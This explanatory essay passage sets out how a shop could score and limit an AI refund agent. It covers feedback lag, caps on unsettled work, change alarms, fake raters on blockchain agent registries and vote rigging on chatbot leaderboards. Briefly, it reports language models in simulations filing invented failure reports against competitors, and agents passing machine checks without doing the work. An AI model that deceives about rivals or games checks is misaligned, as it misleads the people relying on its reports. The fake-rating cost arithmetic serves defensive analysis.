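The shop could count a refund as a success only after enough time has passed for a mistake to surface. In the earlier example, the 2,800 wrong refunds would never have raised the agent's score. Promotion would be slower, though. An agent that needs 1,500 clean refunds can complete them in seven and a half days, but the last of them wouldn't count until three weeks after the agent started.

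Waiting for feedback doesn't help with mistakes that are never discovered. In the model in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), a seller gets credit for admitting that a product is poor and loses credit if the system detects a lie, while an undetected lie leaves the score unchanged. If a seller admits 80 percent of its defects and the system detects a quarter of the ones it hides, the score settles at about 0.94. Counting every undetected lie as honesty would raise it only to 0.95, so withholding that credit hardly makes the score more accurate.

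Holding back credit also leaves an agent's existing permissions in place, so one that already works alone can still pay 2,800 wrong refunds before anyone complains.

### Limiting unsettled work

To limit those losses, the shop can cap the total value of refunds that are too recent for mistakes to have surfaced. AgentValve does something similar when it reserves trust until the payer gives feedback. With 200 refunds a day at $50 each and a lag of 14 days, $140,000 in refunds is unsettled at any time. A cap of $20,000 would hold the agent to about 29 refunds a day. If the shop could settle each refund within two days, the same cap would allow all 200.

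Sirur and Muller likewise recommend a shorter lag or a limit on the rate of transactions, although they tested neither as a defense. Random checks are a cheap way to shorten the lag for frequent mistakes. If an agent gets one refund in ten wrong and the staff check ten a day, at a cost of $20, they have a 65 percent chance of catching a mistake on the first day and an 88 percent chance by the end of the second. If the agent gets one in 100 wrong, the chance on the first day is only about 10 percent, so the cap should continue to cover refunds that nobody has checked.

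The same reasoning applies to updates. After the 2026 complaints, Anthropic promised trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. A trial has to last longer than the feedback lag. If mistakes take two weeks to surface, three days of good results mean little. If the new version handles a tenth of the refunds for the first 14 days, it processes 280 before the first complaint instead of 2,800.

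### Detecting a change

The shop could keep all of its old evidence, rather than steadily discounting it, until something suggests that the agent has changed. ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer a model that estimates which hidden state the agent is in. A run of failures then points to a bad state without erasing what was learned about the good one from earlier tasks. But someone must estimate how often the agent switches states, and a new version may behave in a way that fits none of the known ones.

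A running total, as in the factory scheme that Lucas evaluated, is simpler. Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 5 percent. Each failure is five times as likely after the change, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the total. Each success is slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.04. The total never goes below zero, and the shop investigates when it reaches 9, which takes at least six failures close together. False alarms then occur no more than once in about 8,100 tasks on average, while a real change takes roughly 220 tasks to detect. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent takes about 2,200 tasks to detect.

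An agent that handles 200 refunds a day completes 220 in just over a day. But if the evidence comes from complaints that take 14 days to arrive, the alarm comes after about 15 days, and a better statistical test could save at most one day. Checking ten random refunds a day would be even slower for a change this small, because staff would need about 22 days to check 220. With 50 checks a day, at a cost of $100, the alarm would come in four or five days.

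## False feedback and fake raters

A better alarm doesn't help if it relies on false reports. A good score brings an agent work and permissions, so some people will lie to raise their own agent's score or lower a rival's.

The vendor of the shop's refund agent might pose as a satisfied customer and report successes that never happened. A rival vendor might report invented failures, as some of the language models in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations did to their competitors. Two vendors might collude by praising each other, as the sellers of the fake painting did. Sybil identities make all these lies more powerful, because one person with a thousand accounts can outvote nine hundred honest shops.

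Weighting failures heavily makes it easier to attack a rival with false reports. Suppose an agent has 200 successes and no failures, and loses its autonomy if its beta score falls below 0.95. If successes and failures have equal weight, a rival needs ten false failure reports to demote it. A failure weight of 3 reduces that number to four, and a weight of 10 reduces it to one. Designers who penalize failures heavily should therefore check that the reported failures are real.

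### Dropping the raters who disagree

The simplest defense is to ignore raters whose reports don't fit with everyone else's. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska proposed a version of this for the beta score in *Filtering Out Unfair Ratings in Bayesian Reputation Systems* (2004). The system draws a separate beta curve from each rater's own reports about an agent. If the agent's overall score falls in the extreme tails of that curve, the system drops that rater. It then recalculates the overall score and repeats the test until every remaining rater passes.

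Suppose nine honest shops each report 18 successes and 2 failures, and one rival reports 20 failures. The overall score is 0.81. With a cutoff of 1 percent in each tail, each honest shop's report is consistent with scores above about 0.66, while the rival's is consistent only with scores below 0.20. Because 0.81 is outside the rival's range, the system drops the rival's report, and the score rises to 0.90.

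If the rival opens 40 accounts, the same filter helps the rival. The overall score falls to 0.17, which is consistent with the fake accounts' ratings but not with the honest shops' ratings. The system therefore drops all nine honest shops, and the score falls to 0.001.

A majority of fake raters is enough to defeat the filter, but a minority can do it too. With four fakes among thirteen raters, the overall score is 0.62, which is too far from both the honest shops' ratings and the fakes' ratings. A filter that tests every rater against that score would drop all thirteen. Small lies are also hard to catch. If five rivals each report 14 successes and 6 failures, they lower the score from 0.90 to 0.83, and the filter keeps all five reports.

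The filter also relies on honest raters agreeing. If the agent always misreads one shop's unusual returns policy, that shop's honest reports will look like an attack, even though they are the ones that other shops with similar policies most need to see.

### Weighing raters by their past accuracy

Teacy, Patel and colleagues introduced TRAVOS, one of the systems in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, in *TRAVOS* (2006). Each party compares a rater's past advice with what happened next, rather than checking whether the rater agrees with the majority.

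Suppose a rater puts an agent's reliability at 0.95. The shop looks up this rater's earlier ratings in a similar range, say 0.8 to 1, and counts the good and bad outcomes of its own dealings with the agents that received them. It then draws a beta curve from these counts. The rater's weight is the share of the area under the curve that lies between 0.8 and 1.

| Shop's results after similar advice | Weight of the new advice |
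|---|---|
| 10 successes, 0 failures | 0.91 |
| No results yet | 0.20 |
| 3 successes, 7 failures | 0.0002 |

A low weight moves the advice towards the uniform prior, in both its average and its certainty. A stranger's report of 20 successes and no failures then counts as about 0.9 successes and 0.3 failures. Because each report also adds part of a failure, a thousand such reports from strangers can't push the score above about 0.74. This gives decent protection against Sybil identities with no history, although they could still lift a bad agent above a low threshold.

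Teacy and colleagues found in simulation that TRAVOS generally gave better estimates than the beta score with the majority filter when many raters lied. This advantage couldn't appear in Kerr and Cohen's market, because its buyers always told the truth.

TRAVOS is limited by its need for history. A shop can judge a rater only after receiving its advice and dealing with the same agents, and by then the shop may have enough experience not to need advice. A new shop has no such history with any rater. A patient cheat can also build up a record by giving accurate advice about agents it doesn't care about, and then lie about the one it does. Giving ten accurate reports first is worth the effort if the lie helps an agent gain control of a large budget.

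Jøsang and Ismail's rule gives no weight to raters without a record. This is safer against fake raters who use new accounts, but it also excludes ratings from every honest newcomer.

### Why no formula can treat all accounts alike

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that a large class of reputation formulas can't solve the problem of fake accounts.

A reputation system can be modeled as a network in which each account may trust others to different degrees, with a formula that turns the network into a score for each account. A formula is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of trust and not on whose accounts they are. It is Sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing by adding fake accounts. It is a theorem that no symmetric formula is Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score.

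The proof works by copying the network. Suppose a network has 100 accounts, Ann has the best score, and a cheat has a poor one. The cheat opens 99 accounts and uses them to copy the entire network, with himself in the same position in the copy as in the original. One of his fakes now has the same position in the copy as Ann has in the original, so a formula that depends only on the network's structure must give them the same score.

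An asymmetric formula can do better because it starts from particular accounts. The shop might start from itself. If it trusts an auditor at 0.9 and the auditor trusts an agent at 0.8, that path gives the agent a score of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The formula uses the path with the highest score. Fake accounts can make a path longer, but each extra step multiplies the score by at most 1, so it can't raise the score.

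More generally, Cheng and Friedman show that formulas of this kind resist Sybil identities when lengthening a path never increases the trust it carries and splitting a path among several fakes never makes it count for more. The result applies to a fixed network, so it doesn't cover a cheat who earns a real link through honest work and abuses it later.

Starting from trusted accounts is therefore necessary but not sufficient. EigenTrust does this too, by sending a fixed share of trust back to a few chosen users in every round. Suppose that share is 10 percent. If a group of fakes trust only one another, they keep 90 percent of their trust each round and receive X more from honest users. Their total T settles where T = X + 0.9T, so they can hold 10X, or ten times the trust that honest users send them in a round.

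AgentValve's network of dollar limits comes closer to what the theorem requires, because the amount at risk can rise only if honest accounts extend more trust. But a stranger without a path gets nothing, and two shops that start from different accounts may get different answers about the same agent. With a single public score, somebody has to choose the starting accounts, and everyone who uses the score has to trust that choice.

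### What happened on three blockchains

ERC-8004, the standard for public agent registries, lets anyone rate an agent except its owner or authorized operators. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers all registrations and feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in early 2026 to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
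| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

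"Evidence of an interaction" means a declared proof of payment or a link to a task. Real customers may not have bothered to add either, so the researchers also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers there had ever made the kind of digital-dollar transfer that agents commonly use for payments, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the feedback. This test was lenient because it counted a payment to anybody, but it would still miss customers who paid some other way or used a free service.

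On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents, or 41 percent, had no link to any description of what they did. Only 16 percent had a valid description that named a service, so it is unclear what most of the reviewers were rating.

If the scores measured quality, an agent with ratings on two blockchains should do similarly well on both. But scores were not significantly correlated across blockchains, either for the 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base or for the 28 with feedback on both Ethereum and Base. This is only modest evidence that the scores don't measure quality, because nearly all of the 159 scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate.

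### Who paid for the reviewer's account

The researchers flagged reviewers by tracing who funded their accounts. A new account normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for posting a rating, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers identified each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on, and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. They also linked groups across blockchains when the same address had funded both, and ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain.

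A shared funder is suspicious but doesn't prove fraud. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange can have the same first funder. Ignoring smart contracts doesn't solve this, because exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts. The study reports neither an exclusion for exchanges nor a false-positive rate. A platform that pays the first fees for all its new users would also make them look like one person. A careful cheat can escape the test by funding each fake rater from a different exchange.

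The behavior of some groups of reviewers is much harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through the same contract. Each account gave ten agents a perfect score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89 percent of those records were scores of 100.

TrustAgent, a company that sells filtered scores, gives a reason for caution about the totals in *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*. Its funding test flagged only 8.8 percent of the records for a sample of 150 Base agents in July 2026. TrustAgent attributes the difference to a few very busy agents that dominate any count of records. One agent held 75 percent of all 374,082 records on Base, written by only 62 addresses.

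That explanation doesn't quite work, because the earlier study's figure of 86.8 percent counts each agent once, however many records it has, and the number of rated agents had hardly changed by July. So the two tests must differ a good deal in whom they flag. Most feedback on Base clearly can't support a decision to trust an agent, but the share that is deliberately fake is much less certain.

### Coordinated but not necessarily dishonest

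Some coordinated feedback is probably honest. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. They had 980 feedback records, and a single address had written 645 of them, covering 576 different agents. Almost all of those 645 records came from automatic checks, such as whether the agent was online.

A program that checks whether agents respond is useful, and it is fine for one address to run it. Averaging its results with customer ratings to produce a trust score is misleading, because an agent that is always online may still get half its refunds wrong.

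The effect on scores also varied. On Ethereum, the median score of agents that still had feedback fell by 11 points after the researchers removed the flagged records, which suggests that the flagged reviewers had inflated it. The median fell by 15.9 points for agents with a working description and a named service, so the inflation was greatest for agents that somebody might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, scores rose by a median of 9.1 points. One group of 20 linked reviewers there wrote 21,863 records, and nearly three-quarters of these gave a middling score of 70, which looks more like automated reviewing than promotion.

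Later counts show that the registries have grown, but not that the feedback has improved. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 networks on August 3, 2026. Base had 79 percent of the feedback but only 10.5 percent of the identities. They found fewer records on BNB Smart Chain than the May study did, so the two studies evidently counted differently and shouldn't be compared to calculate growth for each chain. Zhang and colleagues reported more than 550,000 identities by October.

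At the start of December, Aspern, a commercial tracker, showed 911,582 ratings, 34 percent of them from ten addresses, and exactly one rater for 92 percent of rated agents. These figures are rough at best, since Aspern's count of registrations is about four times the one from October. But if most rated agents have only one rater, neither a majority filter nor a median can protect them, because there are no other ratings to contradict a false one.

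### A better score for three cents

An agent needs surprisingly few fake ratings to improve a simple average. Suppose it has n ratings with an average of m, the maximum rating is 100, and buyers trust agents that score at least τ. After k perfect fakes, the average is

(n × m + 100 × k) / (n + k)

Setting this to at least τ and solving for k gives

k ≥ n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

An agent with 20 ratings that average 85 needs 10 perfect ratings (20 × 5/10) to raise its average to 90. Those 10 ratings cost about 3 cents on Base, at the median price of $0.0027 each, and 55 cents on Ethereum.

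The price of cheating rises only in proportion to the number of honest ratings. With 2,000 honest ratings instead of 20, the cheat needs 1,000 fakes, which cost $2.70 on Base. A stricter threshold helps somewhat more. To reach 99 instead of 90, the agent with 20 ratings needs 280 fakes, which cost 76 cents. Few agents have that much protection. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90.

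The deployed registry doesn't limit ratings to 100. A single rating of 190 would raise the average of the agent with 20 ratings to 90, and a single rating of −1,700 would lower it to zero. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero.

Such numbers can appear without malice. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those were labeled as revenue. On Ethereum, some reviewers rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, so an honest five out of five could lower an agent's average.

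There has been little money to steal so far. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received 70 cents. That is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating, and this cost won't rise just because agents start to handle larger sums.

An early Ethereum draft of the standard anticipated much of this, warning that averages not filtered by rater are "subject to Sybil/spam attacks". It required an agent to authorize each customer to leave feedback, which it called only a partial defense against spam. This also let an agent refuse to authorize a customer it had just let down. The deployed version dropped the authorization and instead requires anyone who asks for an average to name the raters to include.

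The shop is the right party to make that decision, but it still has to know which raters to include. The designers expected other services to rate the raters, but the May study found no such services. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum post about Ethereum, adds that agents rarely rate one another and that most feedback comes from ordinary accounts. Most raters therefore have no reputation of their own to judge them by.

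### Rigged votes on chatbot leaderboards

Fake raters can also influence public rankings of the models that agents run on. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these rankings, users see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. Hiding the names should make it hard to vote for a favorite.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could manipulate a leaderboard that ranks models by votes. Models have recognizable styles, and the researchers could tell which model had written an answer more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker can therefore identify the target's answers and always vote for or against them. In an offline simulation without defenses, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

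An attacker on Chatbot Arena who votes only on the target model's answers wastes a lot of time, because the site had more than 190 models and each appeared in only about 1 percent of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster attack that also uses votes between other models. The site calculated all its ratings together, so these votes could change the target's rank too, for example by lowering a close competitor's rating. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's position.

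Neither study shows that anybody has rigged the real site this way. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it worked with Huang and colleagues to add more. These measures make each fake account more expensive, though they don't make votes truthful. The ERC-8004 registries have nothing that makes fake accounts more expensive.

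A leaderboard also measures the wrong thing for the shop. It ranks models by how much strangers like their answers, and customers would like an agent that approves every refund, including those the shop should refuse.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows several defenses applied to the agent with 20 honest ratings that average 85, assuming all 20 are below 90. The costs are illustrative and based on Base's median fee.

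| Rule | What a cheat needs to reach 90 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average of any values | One rating of 190 | 0.3 cents |
| Average of ratings from 0 to 100 | 10 ratings of 100 | 3 cents |
| Median | 20 ratings of 100 | 5 cents |
| Average, one rating per account | 10 accounts with one rating each | 3 cents plus the cost of funding the accounts |
| Average, one vote per funding source | 10 accounts with unrelated funders | Depends on how hard it is to get separate funding |

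A median stops one absurd value from ruining a score, but in this example it only doubles the number of fake ratings needed. It also ignores rare disasters, so shops should not base refund permissions on it. An agent that earns 100 on nine tasks out of ten and 0 on the tenth has a median of 100. If ratings record only success or failure, the median is a perfect 1 for any agent that succeeds more than half the time.

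Limiting each account's influence stops the crudest abuse. The study found one reviewer on Base that had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A cheat can open more accounts, though, so the researchers suggest limiting the influence of each funding source instead. TrustAgent already gives all accounts with the same first funder a single shared vote. To get ten votes, a cheat then needs ten unrelated funders, which takes more effort than opening ten accounts. But thousands of honest customers who first funded their accounts from the same exchange may also have to share one vote.

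Requiring proof of payment means a fake customer has to buy something, but the purchase may cost very little. A vendor who buys from itself gets the money back and pays only the fees. On a marketplace that takes 5 percent, ten fake purchases of $40 cost the vendor $20. A rival can't get the money back but may still pay little if prices are low. Jin and colleagues found an average of 5.5 cents per payment in a system that many agents use on Base, so ten real purchases at that price would cost 55 cents.

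Somebody also has to check the proof of payment, because the registry accepts whatever the reviewer writes in that field. The funding test flagged 92.6 percent of the 770 records on Base that declared a payment, the same share as among records with no evidence. Checking isn't always simple, because 668 of the 669 payments that the researchers traced had gone into one shared holding account, which doesn't identify the agent that did the work. CryptoSlate points out that if larger payments earn a rater more influence, big spenders look more credible than they are.

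A payment is most useful as a defense when it limits how much harm a liar can do. In AgentValve, a malicious buyer could send payments through honest agents and leave negative feedback to destroy the trust between them. The buyer must first pay honest agents to gain the links this attack needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a chain can have at most H links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between them. With chains of up to four links, $100 of real purchases could destroy up to $300 of trust, which a well-funded rival might still consider worth the money.

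The most reliable remedy is to depend less on opinions and, for work that allows it, have a program check the outcome. Tests can show whether code runs, and a delivery record can show whether a parcel arrived. Fake accounts can't change the result of such a check, as long as the agent's vendor doesn't control the checker.

An agent can learn to pass a machine check without doing the job well. A check that is easy to automate may also fail to measure what matters, as with the program that only tests whether agents are online. False inputs cause errors too. If a courier wrongly marks a parcel as delivered, the check will count a correct refund as a failure.

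The shop has an advantage over a buyer who relies on a public registry because it holds most of the evidence. It can check each refund against the order, the payment and the returns policy, and use its random audits for cases the records can't settle, such as whether a coat was already torn when the customer opened the box. Outside ratings can still help the shop choose which agents to try, but it doesn't need them to decide which refunds an agent may pay on its own.
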